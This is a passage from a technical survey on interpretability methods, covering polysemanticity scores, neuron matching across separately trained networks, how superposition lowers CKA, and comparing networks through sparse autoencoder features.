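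Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, give a reason to look beyond the texts that activate a neuron most strongly. They recorded activations in several language models for texts from known categories. For many neurons, each category had its own roughly bell-shaped range of activations. Typical science and technology texts activated one neuron in a Llama model near the middle of its range. Texts near the lower end included sport and world news, and those near the upper end mixed technology with business, so someone who read only the top texts would describe this neuron incorrectly.

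These ranges also affect what the models do. When the researchers tried to remove a category by changing only the activations in its range, they disrupted other categories less than when they switched off the whole neuron. The difference was up to 25 percentage points. However, they studied coordinates of the models' hidden states, where mixed responses are to be expected.

Haider and colleagues rank neurons by their activations for each labelled category and call a neuron polysemantic if it is in the top 30% for more than one. In GPT-2, positive and negative film reviews shared over 60% of their top neurons, against 30% expected by chance. But a neuron that is highly active for every text would also be in the top 30% for both. To count as evidence of polysemanticity, a neuron's activation should be higher for both categories than for other inputs.

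### Choosing a score

The choice depends mainly on the kind of model and on what the researcher can supply as an outside standard:

| Score | What it requires | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoSemanticity score | Image encoder | Comparing SAE units in a vision model | Low for broad concepts and for neurons that are rarely near zero |
| Clarity and polysemanticity (SemanticLens) | Image encoder | Distinguishing vague neurons from those with two themes | Uses only top activations |
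| Polysemanticity Index | CLIP, class labels, text prompts | Finding neurons to inspect by hand | Unstable, with a faulty test for S |
| Tversky-based score | A trained SAE | Comparing units when no suitable encoder exists | Low for concepts with varied surroundings |
| Vocabulary kurtosis | Model weights only | Screening many neurons in a language model | Ignores whether the tokens are related |
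| AI or human judge | Top inputs for each neuron | Checking a sample of neurons | Depends on the instructions |

If reliable labels exist for the concepts, it is best to start by comparing neurons with them directly, because the results are easy to interpret. For an image model without labels, SemanticLens's two measures are a good default. Together they distinguish a neuron with two themes from one with no clear theme, and repeating them with a second encoder shows whether the result depends on the choice of encoder. For a language model, kurtosis can narrow thousands of neurons to a few hundred, but someone still has to read the texts that activate them, including texts that activate them only moderately.

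Two controls are useful with any score. One is to score random groups of inputs of the same size, which gives the value to expect from a neuron with no preference. The other is to rotate the layer at random and score it again. If the rotated neurons score as well as the originals, either the layer's axes have no special meaning or the score cannot detect that meaning.

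## Finding the same neuron in two networks

We can also learn about a neuron by looking for its counterpart in a second network. Neuron matching does so by correlating single columns of one network's activation matrix with single columns of the other's. It needs no labels or embedding model, only the responses of both networks to the same inputs. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the score, but rotating the activation space can lower it.

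The first step is to correlate every neuron in X with every neuron in Y. Rescaling a neuron does not change its correlations, so each neuron in network A has a perfect match in network C. For networks A and B, the correlations are:

| | B: (cat + car)/√2 | B: (cat − car)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: cat | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| A: car | 0.71 | −0.71 |

### Ways of pairing neurons

One of the two procedures in *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) is one-to-one matching, which gives every neuron its own partner and chooses the pairs with the largest total correlation. Standard algorithms find the best pairing without trying every one. A and B have only two possible pairings. Pairing "cat" with "cat plus car" and "car" with "cat minus car" gives correlations of 0.71 and −0.71, which average 0. The other pairing gives 0.71 twice, so it is the better one and the score is 0.71.

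Many-to-one matching, which Li and colleagues call semi-matching, pairs each neuron in X with the neuron in Y that correlates with it most, even if that neuron is already paired. The score for A and B is again 0.71. But this method favors wide layers because they have more candidates. Suppose one network has only a cat neuron and another has only a car neuron. These neurons are uncorrelated, yet each network scores 1 when matched to network A, which has both.

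Khosla and Williams developed soft matching to avoid this problem and to compare layers of unequal width. It lets a neuron divide its weight among several partners:

s(X, Y) = max Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ xᵢ^T yⱼ

Here xᵢ and yⱼ are single neurons' columns, centered and scaled to length 1, so xᵢ^T yⱼ is their correlation. P is a table of nonnegative weights. If the layers have p_X and p_Y neurons, each row of P must sum to 1/p_X and each column to 1/p_Y, so that all neurons in a layer count equally. The score is the maximum over all such tables. When the layers have the same width, it equals the average correlation from one-to-one matching.

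The network with only a cat neuron now scores 0.5 with network A, because half of A's neurons have no counterpart in it. The equal weights also make the score sensitive to copies. If a network has ten identical cat neurons and one car neuron, its soft-matching score with A is 0.59, although every neuron has an exact counterpart. Many-to-one matching gives 1 in both directions, so reporting it alongside the soft-matching score can show that two networks differ mainly in how many copies of each neuron they have.

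The last procedure, mutual nearest neighbours, keeps a pair of neurons only if each is the other's best match. It produces a list of pairs instead of an average, and may leave many neurons unpaired. Because there is no minimum correlation, the most strongly correlated pair in the table always qualifies unless there are ties, so even two unrelated networks have at least one match. A count of these pairs should therefore be compared with a control.

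### What the gap between matching and CKA means

A and B have a CKA of 1 but a matching score of 0.71. Their geometry is the same, so the lower matching score must come from a difference in their axes. For A and C, the matching score is 1 and CKA is 0.714, so the neurons are the same but vary by different amounts.

The gap can be much larger in a wide layer. In the earlier example, a Hadamard matrix mixed 512 single-feature neurons so that each responded to all 512 features. If the features are uncorrelated and equally strong, every correlation between an original and a mixed neuron is 0.04 or −0.04. The matching score is at most 0.04, while CKA is still 1. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows that, in general, the correlation between a single-feature neuron and one that mixes n such features equally is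 1/√n.

The gap does not show which network has the mixed neurons, or whether either has any. Swapping A and B leaves both numbers unchanged, and the two networks could each mix the same features in different ways. A matching score also has no fixed meaning by itself, because the best of many candidates will correlate somewhat by chance. The score after a random rotation of one layer is a useful baseline.

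### Matching layers and neurons together

To match neurons within layers, a researcher must first decide which layers to compare. Researchers usually pair each layer in the first network with the layer in the second that matches it best. Several layers in the first network may then be paired with the same layer in the second, leaving other layers in the second without a match.

In *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport*, Shah and Khosla (2025) apply soft matching to neurons and then to layers. They first match the neurons of every pair of layers, taking the distance between two neurons as 1 minus their correlation, and calculate the total weighted distance for each pair of layers. They then use these totals to match the layers, choosing weights that minimise the overall distance while giving every layer in a network equal total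 weight. A layer in a shallow network can divide its weight among several layers of a deeper one. To score the result, they use the matched neurons to predict each neuron's activations on new inputs, and average the correlations between predicted and actual activations.

One study compared six pairs of language models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families on 2,552 prompts. Early layers matched early layers and late layers matched late ones, although the method does not require this order. For Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, the score was 0.558, compared with 0.505 when each layer was matched independently. But a control that shuffled the layer assignments and kept the neuron matching scored 0.510. Across the six pairs, the advantage over this control was only 0.009 to 0.048, so the order in which layers matched is more informative than the gain in score.

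Shah and Khosla also offer a version that rotates layers before matching them. This is useful for comparing geometry, but it does not preserve the neuron axes.

### Early counts of recurring neurons

Li and colleagues trained four networks based on AlexNet on ImageNet, each from different random weights. All reached about 59% accuracy. Many neurons in the first convolutional layer of one network had nearly perfect counterparts in another, but 17% had no match with a correlation above 0.5. The unmatched share was 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers and 75% in the fifth. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, gave similar matches.

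Where one-to-one and many-to-one matching gave different results, the one-to-one match was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks may use different numbers of neurons for the same function. If one network has six neurons for human faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching must pair one of the six with an almost unrelated neuron.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that recur across five existing copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting weights. They correlated the neurons' activations over 100 million tokens. For each neuron, they found the highest correlation in each of the other four models and averaged the four values. They then subtracted the same average computed after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer, which is approximately a rotation. They called a neuron universal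 if the difference exceeded 0.5.

By this standard, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium were universal. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, which is from another model family. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, but the universal neurons did differ from the rest. They were usually off and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that detect one specific thing, while the other neurons' inputs had a roughly normal distribution. Many universal neurons had clear interpretations. Some responded to a single word, others to a grammatical form or a topic, and 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet each had a neuron that responded to it.

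A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), tracked such neurons through training. They appeared early and became more common, and most stayed universal, especially in later layers. Setting their outputs to zero changed the models' predictions much more than zeroing other neurons did.

### Rosetta Neurons and model size

Dravid and colleagues extended the search to much larger models and to networks that differ in more than their starting weights. They call neurons that recur across independently trained models Rosetta Neurons. In transformers, they considered only feed-forward neurons, recorded after the nonlinearity, where the activations have a privileged basis. They correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the other, across all layers, and kept the pairs that were mutual nearest neighbours.

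The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had between about 100 million and 30 billion parameters. Each comparison used about 10 million tokens. Different models can split the same text into different tokens, so the researchers averaged activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both models shared. For vision, they matched image generators with models that analyse images, of up to 5 billion parameters, using 50,000 generated images. In a check with two image-analysis models, they found about 93% as many pairs with generated images as with real ones.

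In both domains, the number of Rosetta Neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many Rosetta Neurons, so their share falls to about 40% of what it was. The power laws fit the counts closely, with R² around 0.99, though each was fitted to only three to six points.

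The researchers also compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. All sizes had the same kind of training and had seen the same number of tokens:

| Parameters | Neurons | Matches before training | Matches after training | Share matched after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3,072 | 51 | 517 | 16.8 |
| 31 million | 6,144 | 101 | 778 | 12.7 |
| 70 million | 12,288 | 143 | 1,535 | 12.5 |
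| 160 million | 36,864 | 97 | 3,156 | 8.6 |
| 410 million | 98,304 | 106 | 5,178 | 5.3 |

The exponent for the trained models is 0.68, and it changed little after about 50 billion tokens of training. Untrained networks had few matches and no clear trend with size. In another control, the researchers shuffled the inputs of one trained model and found only about 20 to 100 matches per pair, again with no systematic growth. The trend therefore depends on shared responses to the same inputs. It also held under a looser rule that matched two neurons if each was among the other's several best matches.

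The share of recurring neurons depends heavily on how "recurring" is defined. For Pythia models with 160 million parameters, it is 8.6% by the definition used here but 1.26% by Gurnee and colleagues' stricter one. Counts from different studies are comparable only if they use the same matching rule, threshold and number of models.

### Selectivity among matched and unmatched neurons

Rosetta Neurons were also more selective in larger models. In Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, the average vocabulary kurtosis of Rosetta Neurons, described in the previous section, rose with model size, while the average for other neurons stayed low. In vision models, GPT-5.4 classified a larger share of Rosetta Neurons and a smaller share of other neurons as monosemantic as model size increased. Dravid and colleagues call this separation the Neuron Polarization Effect. They also measured the kurtosis of the neurons'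 inputs, which works for both language and vision models, and found a similar pattern in one model family of each kind.

In larger Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, the text that most activated Rosetta Neurons also came increasingly from code and mathematics, relative to how common these were in the dataset. Randomly chosen unmatched neurons showed no such consistent shift.

To test whether the models rely on Rosetta Neurons, the researchers switched off 2,672 of them in Pythia-160M, about 7% of its neurons. The model became much worse at predicting text. Switching off the same number of unmatched neurons, spread over the layers in the same way, did far less damage.

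The clearest example of selectivity is a neuron in Pythia-6.9B that responds to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues selected it using ordinary training text, then tested it on a collection of functions in six programming languages. They ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and took the highest-ranked ones until they had as many tokens as the whole JavaScript portion. They measured the result with F1, which combines the share of selected functions that are JavaScript with the share of JavaScript functions selected:

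| Selection method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.06 |
| Unmatched JavaScript neuron | 0.09 |
| Filter based on word patterns in JavaScript examples | 0.83 |
| Asking Pythia-6.9B to name the language | 0.98 |
| Rosetta JavaScript neuron | 0.98 |

The unmatched neuron came from the same layer, and a language model had also labelled it as a JavaScript neuron from its top activations. On the new data, it responded to other web code as well, including PHP. This shows how top activations can make a broad neuron look specific.

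The selected code was also useful for training. The researchers trained GPT-2 further on each selection and measured its perplexity on new JavaScript code, where lower values mean better predictions. Perplexity fell from 6.73 to 3.02 with the Rosetta neuron's selection, almost the same as the 3.01 with the true JavaScript portion. It fell to 3.23 with the unmatched neuron's selection and 3.59 with random code.

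One Rosetta Neuron separates JavaScript from five other languages almost perfectly in these results, but they do not show how it responds to other text, such as ordinary prose. Comparing two neurons also cannot establish how matched and unmatched neurons differ in general. The averages over many neurons are better evidence for that.

### A model of limited capacity

Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with a model in which features compete for clean neurons. They rank features by importance, meaning how much each helps the network, and assume that the importance of the r-th feature is proportional to r^(−β), with β > 1. Each feature has an isolation score sᵣ, which is the variance it contributes to its most dedicated neuron divided by all the other variance in that neuron. A neuron that mixes two features equally, as in network B, gives each an isolation score of at most 1.

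The network divides a limited budget of isolation, proportional to its number of neurons N, among the features. It maximises

Σᵣ r^(−β) log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ κN,

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a mixed feature cleaner helps a lot at first, but further improvements help less and less.

At the optimum, a little more isolation must bring the same benefit for every feature that receives any. This makes r^(−β)/(1 + sᵣ) constant across those features, which gives

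sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for r < r₀,

and 0 for less important features. The cutoff r₀ depends on the budget. Adding up the isolation scores gives a total roughly proportional to r₀^β, so r₀ grows in proportion to N^(1/β). Rosetta Neurons correspond to features whose isolation exceeds a fixed threshold, and their number grows at the same rate.

For example, suppose β = 2 and r₀ = 100. The 50th feature then has an isolation of 3. With four times as many neurons, r₀ doubles to 200 and the same feature's isolation rises to 15. Twice as many features now pass the threshold, and the ones that had already passed it are cleaner. The model therefore predicts that as neurons are added, the number of features that pass grows more slowly than the number of neurons, and selectivity rises.

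Isolation also determines how well neurons match. If a feature has isolation s in both networks and everything else in the two neurons is unrelated, their correlation is s/(1 + s), which is 0.5 for s = 1 and 0.9 for s = 9.

The observed exponents correspond to values of β between about 1.4 and 2, but Dravid and colleagues did not measure β independently. The model therefore explains why the exponent could be below 1 but does not predict its value. It also assumes that each network mixes its less important features in its own way, which makes polysemantic neurons hard to match. Simulations produced the predicted exponents, but the simulated networks were built with the same assumption. Because the model assumes that polysemantic neurons are hard to match, it is not evidence that they fail to recur.

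The trend also does not hold for every model. The image model DINOv2 showed steady growth in Rosetta Neurons, but its successor, DINOv3, did not. DINOv3's training includes an extra constraint on internal representations, which Dravid and colleagues suspect is the cause.

### A recurring neuron can still be polysemantic

In these studies, recurring neurons tend to be more selective, but recurrence does not show that a neuron is monosemantic, because separately trained networks could share a polysemantic one. Li and colleagues raised this possibility in 2015 when they asked whether neurons that respond to both wheels and faces appear consistently because they are useful or are just imperfect results of training.

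A monosemantic neuron, which responds to only one feature, can also lack a counterpart in the other network. Network A's cat neuron is monosemantic, but its best match in network B has a correlation of only 0.71 with it. In real networks, one model may have a monosemantic neuron for a rare feature that another model has not learned or represents across many neurons.

Two neurons can have a correlation close to 1 and still respond to different features. Suppose both respond equally to a feature present in 10% of inputs, and one also responds just as strongly to an unrelated feature present in 0.1%. If the features are independent, the neurons have a correlation of 0.99, although only one is monosemantic. Gurnee and colleagues consider a similar explanation for the many near-duplicate neurons they found within a single model. The duplicates may respond to the same common features but to different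 rare ones.

The evidence that the two properties occur together also relies on indirect measures, such as vocabulary kurtosis and GPT-5.4's judgments, so Dravid and colleagues present their results as trends across populations. Matching is a good way to find neurons worth examining, but researchers still have to test what each one responds to.

### Shared structure that no single neuron carries

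Small groups of neurons in two networks can carry similar information even where single neurons do not match. Li and colleagues predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in another, with a penalty that favored using few of them. Reasonably accurate predictions needed an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. For the later layers, predictions were poor even without the penalty, and the researchers could not explain why.

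In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) searched directly for matching groups of neurons. Two groups match if a linear combination of the neurons in either group can approximate each neuron in the other, within a chosen error. The method looks for the smallest matching groups. For A and B, it finds no single-neuron matches, but it matches the two neurons of A, as a group, with the two neurons of B. In image classifiers trained from different random initial weights, they found very little similarity of this kind in almost all convolutional layers.

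Despite that result, the networks may have learned related things. A low matching score is evidence that two networks have different neurons, but not that they represent different features, because the test requires every neuron in a group to fit, and a shared direction may be only a small part of many neurons' activity. Dravid and colleagues likewise note that attention heads, circuits and subspaces can carry shared computations without any matching neurons.

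## Comparing networks that store more features than neurons

Two networks can have poorly matching neurons because they spread the same features over their neurons in different ways. CKA can also be low for networks with identical features if their layers store more features than they have neurons, even though CKA ignores rotations. CKA scores a whole layer rather than single neurons, and a low score does not show that the layer has superposition, because networks without superposition can also score low.

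### Packing features into fewer neurons

Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, treat a layer as a linear compression of features. Let Z be a table with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each of f features. Two networks mix the same features into p neurons each:

X = ZW_X and Y = ZW_Y

Each row of W_X is the direction of one feature in the first network's activation space, and each column gives each feature's contribution to one neuron. If the number of neurons p is smaller than the number of features f, the feature directions cannot all be orthogonal. The model assumes that the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1.

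For example, networks D and E each store four rare features in two neurons:

| Network | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| D | cat − car | dog − tree |
| E | cat − dog | car − tree |

If only one feature is present at a time, both networks represent it perfectly. In D, a positive value of the first neuron means a cat and a negative value means a car. Both networks represent the same features, but D pairs cats with cars and E pairs cats with dogs.

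Larger networks can also pack features this way without losing them. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, guarantees exact recovery if few features are active at once and the compression roughly preserves distances between such inputs. Random Gaussian compressions very probably preserve these distances if the number of neurons p is at least on the order of k ln(f/k), where f is the number of features and k is the number active at once. With 10 of 1,000 features active, this is about 46 neurons, multiplied by a constant that the theory does not specify.

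### What CKA measures in this model

With many inputs, Z^T Z is close to n times the identity matrix, because the features are uncorrelated. Then

Y^T X = W_Y^T Z^T Z W_X ≈ n W_Y^T W_X,

and the formula for linear CKA becomes

CKA ≈ ‖W_Y^T W_X‖²_F / (‖W_X^T W_X‖_F ‖W_Y^T W_Y‖_F) = tr(G_X G_Y) / √(tr(G_X²) × tr(G_Y²)).

Here G_X = W_X W_X^T is the Gram matrix of the compression. It has one row and one column per feature, and each entry measures how much two feature directions overlap. The score is the cosine between the two networks' Gram matrices, and the features themselves no longer appear in the formula. Liu and colleagues prove that a common form of RSA has the same limit.

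For networks D and E, all four entries of W_E^T W_D are 1 or −1, so the numerator is 4. Each denominator term is √8, so CKA is 4/8, or 0.5. The two Gram matrices have the same diagonal, but their overlaps are in different places.

To see how low the score can go, suppose every entry of W_X and W_Y is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The earlier calculation for unrelated random layers then applies, with f features in place of n inputs. The numerator is about fp² and the denominator about fp(f + p + 1), so the expected score is about

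p / (p + f + 1).

For 100 neurons and 1,000 features, this is 100/1,101, or 0.09, even though both networks store the same features. In one place, Liu and colleagues give the denominator as p + f − 2, which leaves out a term for the spread of the entries, but the difference is negligible for large networks. They checked the theory with 1,000 features, 16,384 inputs and between 2 and 64 active features, averaging over 200 pairs of random compressions for each setting. The simulated scores closely matched the formulas for CKA, RSA and linear regression.

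Using more inputs does not raise the score, because the low score is not due to sampling error. With 10,000 inputs, the chance level would be about 0.009, so shuffling the inputs would correctly show that the layers are related, but their CKA would still be only 0.09.

The formula may also explain why wider networks look more alike. If the number of features stays at 1,000 and the number of neurons rises from 100 to 500, the expected score rises from 0.09 to 0.33 without any change in what the networks represent. Liu and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for reports that alignment rises with model size. This is plausible, but larger networks probably also learn more features, which would counteract the effect.

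### Why rotation invariance does not help

CKA gives a layer and its rotated copy a score of 1. This is consistent with the score of 0.09 for identical features, because the two compressed layers are not rotations of each other. If they were, W_Y would equal W_X Q for some orthogonal matrix Q, so the Gram matrices would be equal and CKA would be 1.

In network D, an image with both a cat and a car has the same activations as an empty image, because the two features cancel. In network E, these two images have different activations. No rotation or other linear transformation can separate two identical points, so none can turn D's activations into E's. Networks A and B from the earlier examples have as many neurons as features, so neither loses any direction and a rotation can turn one into the other.

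CCA has the same problem, even though it is invariant to more transformations. The canonical correlations between D and E are 1 and 0. For random compressions of f features into p neurons, the mean squared canonical correlation is about p/f, or 0.10 for 100 neurons and 1,000 features. This is also the share of one layer's variance that a linear regression on the other can explain.

Neuron-matching scores also drop. If only one network mixes features, with k equally strong ones in each neuron, the best correlations fall to 1/√k, as described in the previous section. Longon and colleagues also consider two networks that both mix features but group them differently. The correlation then depends on how many features the groups share. In D and E, for example, each neuron mixes two features and the best partners share only one, so the matching score is 0.5.

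### Networks with less in common can score higher

CKA depends on both which features networks store and how they pack them, so it can rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. Suppose one network has one neuron each for cats, cars, dogs and trees, and another has one each for cats, cars, dogs and birds. They share three of their four features, and their CKA is 3/4. Networks D and E share all four of their features, but their CKA is only 0.5.

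In simulations by Liu and colleagues, some pairs of networks that shared only part of their features scored higher than pairs that shared all of them but included a more heavily compressed network. They call this rank inversion. Each network stored 1,000 features, and pairs shared between 70% and 100% of them. One network in each pair had three times as many neurons as the compressed-sensing estimate k ln(f/k), and the other had between one and three times as many.

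They studied partial overlap by simulation because its effect is hard to separate from that of compression in general. For independent Gaussian compressions, however, the calculation above extends easily. If both networks store f features and share a fraction u of them, the numerator shrinks by the factor u and the denominator stays the same:

CKA ≈ u × √( p₁/(p₁ + f + 1) × p₂/(p₂ + f + 1) )

With 50 active features, the compressed-sensing estimate is 150 neurons. The expected CKA is 0.22 for two networks of 450 neurons that share 70% of their features, and 0.20 for a network of 450 neurons and one of 150 that share all their features.

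A low CKA score can therefore mean that two networks have learned different features, that they pack features into their neurons differently, or both. If a large network scores lower with a small network than with another large one, the score alone does not show that the small network has learned different features.

### Low scores without superposition, high scores with it

Networks that give every feature its own neuron can also have a low CKA. They may store different features, or the same ones at different strengths or with different numbers of copies of each. Suppose one network has ten identical cat neurons and one car neuron, and another has one cat neuron and ten car neurons. Their CKA is 20/101, or about 0.20. With 100 copies instead of ten, it is about 0.02. Yamins and Nayebi prove that duplication alone can reduce CKA to zero, even when the networks compute the same function.

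Two layers in superposition can still have a CKA of 1 if they pack their features in the same way. This may happen when features are correlated, a case the theory leaves out. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress records of which words, out of 10,000 common ones, appeared in a passage. The autoencoders gave similar directions to words that often appear together. An overlap between "December" and "Christmas", for example, helps the network reconstruct both instead of adding noise.

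This arrangement was most prominent when the researchers made the compressed layer very narrow or penalised large weights. In that case the best solution is close to a projection onto the data's top principal components. The data alone determines this projection, so two separately trained networks that reach it have nearly the same Gram matrix G and a CKA close to 1, though both still store more features than they have neurons.

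The theory also assumes that the two compressions are unrelated, but in real networks they are at least slightly related. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* compared one small language model with others from six families. The average correlation between matched neurons was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, and the rotation lowered it for every pair. If the compressions were independent and Gaussian, rotating one would make no difference on average. The effect is small, but it reflects only similarity tied to the axes. CKA would also detect similarities in packing that do not depend on the axes.

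The value p/(p + f + 1) is therefore a worst case, not a prediction. Kolling and colleagues found that separately trained image classifiers typically have a CKA above 0.9 in the layer before the output. Such high scores would not occur if the networks heavily compressed equally strong features in unrelated ways. They could occur because the networks pack their features similarly, because there is little superposition, or because a few strong shared features dominate the score.

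### Comparing the recovered features

If the question is which features two networks share, the comparison should use the features instead of the neurons. In practice, this means estimating them with sparse autoencoders (SAEs):

1. Run both networks on the same inputs and set some inputs aside for testing. Train a separate SAE on each network's activations, using different random seeds. A common type, the TopK SAE, keeps only the k most active units for each input and reconstructs the layer's activations from those.
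2. Check each SAE. Measure how much of the variance it reconstructs on the test inputs, remove units that never activate, and train at least one more SAE on the same network to see which units recur.
3. Compare the units' activations on the test inputs. Soft matching shows whether individual units correspond, and CKA compares the two sets of units as a whole. The directions of the units cannot be compared directly, because each network has its own activation space.
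4. Repeat the comparison with a randomly initialised, untrained SAE of the same size and sparsity. Its units are as numerous and as rarely active as those of a trained SAE, so any gain it also produces does not come from recovering features.

Perfect SAEs would recover units for cats, cars, dogs and trees from both network D and network E. Soft matching and CKA scores between these units would be 1, compared with 0.5 between the neurons. Longon and colleagues prove the general result for matching, assuming sparse features, suitable compressions and an exact recovery method. Real SAEs are not exact, so the procedure has to be tested in experiments.

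### Results for toy models

Longon and colleagues generated data with 64 features, each present in 10% of inputs, and trained pairs of small networks to compress and reconstruct them. Each network had 8, 16 or 32 neurons, and the two in a pair differed only in their random starting weights. Because the true features were known, the researchers could inspect how each network packed them, and they found that the two networks did so differently. For almost every neuron, the correlation between its mix of shared features and that of its best counterpart in the other network was below 0.5.

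Replacing neurons with SAE units raised the soft-matching score sharply for networks with 16 and 32 neurons. With 32 neurons, both networks stored nearly all the features, and the score came close to the correct value of 1. In every network, the SAE units also matched the true features better than the neurons did.

The score fell for networks with 8 neurons. The researchers suspect that such small networks stored few features in common, in which case a low score would be right. The goal is an accurate score rather than a high one, and we can check accuracy only when we know which features the networks store.

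Liu and colleagues ran a similar test with 1,024 features, measuring how well a linear regression predicts one system from the other. When they trained encoders with access to the true features, predictions from the recovered features were nearly perfect as long as there were enough neurons for recovery. SAEs trained only on the activations did somewhat worse, but still much better than the raw neurons. The researchers gave these SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active units, an advantage they would not have in practice.

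### Results for vision networks and the brain

Longon and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet50s and pairs of vision transformers on ImageNet, starting from different random weights. They compared the networks in each pair at one intermediate and one deep layer, using 50,000 images. In the transformers, sparse autoencoder (SAE) units matched better than neurons in both layers, with the larger gain in the deep one. In the ResNets, SAE units matched better than neurons in the deep layer but worse in the intermediate one.

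The researchers suggest that the drop occurs because intermediate layers may hold simpler features that are already well separated, so an SAE mostly adds errors. This explanation fits the pattern but has not been tested separately. Nobody knows the true features of these networks, and the researchers acknowledge that SAEs might raise scores by constructing new representations instead of recovering existing ones.

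With linear regression, one network's neurons were generally easier to predict from the other network's SAE units than from its neurons. But predicting SAE units from SAE units worked worse than predicting neurons from neurons in every case except the toy networks with 32 neurons. The researchers suspect that this is because the errors of the two SAEs add up. The better prediction of neurons shows that SAE units are useful predictors, but it doesn't show that both networks contain the same units.

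The brain comparison is also one-sided, because there is too little brain data to train a reliable SAE. The researchers used fMRI scans of four people who each saw 10,000 photographs three times, and predicted activity in the higher areas of the ventral pathway. For the first person, using SAE units instead of neurons improved the predictions by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer. The other three showed similar patterns.

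Liu and colleagues compared 630 pairs of layers from two pretrained image models, DINO and CLIP. SAE units from one layer usually predicted the other layer's neurons better than raw neurons did. However, they trained the two SAEs in each pair jointly, rewarding each network's units for reconstructing the other network's activations, which is the same task they used for scoring. Memorisation does not explain the scores, which come from 10,000 images not used in training, but a nonlinear encoder trained to predict another layer could beat linear regression even without superposition. The toy experiments are therefore better evidence for the theory.

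A different measure gives broadly similar results. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compared each input's ten nearest neighbours across models, in random samples of 1,000 inputs. The overlap was typically higher for SAE units than for the original activations, especially between image models and text models. It was lower for SAE units between some image models trained on several kinds of data.

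### Two autoencoders can disagree about one network

The procedure assumes that an SAE finds a network's features rather than one of many possible sets of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired the units of two SAEs one to one, once by the directions that activate them (the encoder) and once by the directions they add to the reconstruction (the decoder). They counted a unit as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

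SAEs with about 32,000 units trained on the language model Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their units. SAEs with 131,000 units trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of an SAE's units appeared in none of the others. Some of these units had clear interpretations, so a clear interpretation does not show that a unit would appear in another SAE.

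The match between two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same network sets a ceiling for comparisons between networks. If two SAEs on the same network share 42% of their units, finding that SAEs on two different networks share 40% is no evidence that the networks have different features. A study should therefore report the match within each network alongside the match between them.

The type of SAE affects the ceiling. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared several types on one layer of GPT-2. They called a unit stable if a similar one appeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%:

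| SAE type | Active units per token | Variance reconstructed (%) | Stable units (%) | Unstable units (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 91 | 85.6 | 76.4 | 0.6 |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2 | 61.9 | 5.3 |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2 | 52.2 | 9.8 |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 88.4 | 62.0 | 3.4 |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed their inputs less accurately. Allowing more active units made TopK SAEs less stable, as Paulo and Belrose had also found. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharp drop on Pythia-70M, whose layers have 512 dimensions. There, 64% of units were stable across three seeds with 64 active units, 56% with 128 and only 3% with 256. These percentages depend on the model, the dictionary size and the matching rule,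 so they are not directly comparable between studies.

More training makes more units stable, but only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues still found that about 8% of units were unstable after training on 10 billion tokens. Removing many of these units barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, while removing far fewer stable ones did much more damage.

Individual unstable units rarely reappeared across seeds, but together they spanned much the same subspace each time. The SAEs often seem to have learned different axes within the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a shared plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly, but for these 20 they recovered only the plane, not the individual features. For such features, unit-by-unit matching underestimates what two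 networks share.

One alternative is to compare the spaces that the units span. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) pairs the units of different language models by how similarly they activate, then compares the spaces with indexes such as SVCCA. It found similar spaces across a range of models. This approach can detect similar spaces even when their axes differ, so a high score does not show that the individual units correspond.

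### Checking an autoencoder before relying on it

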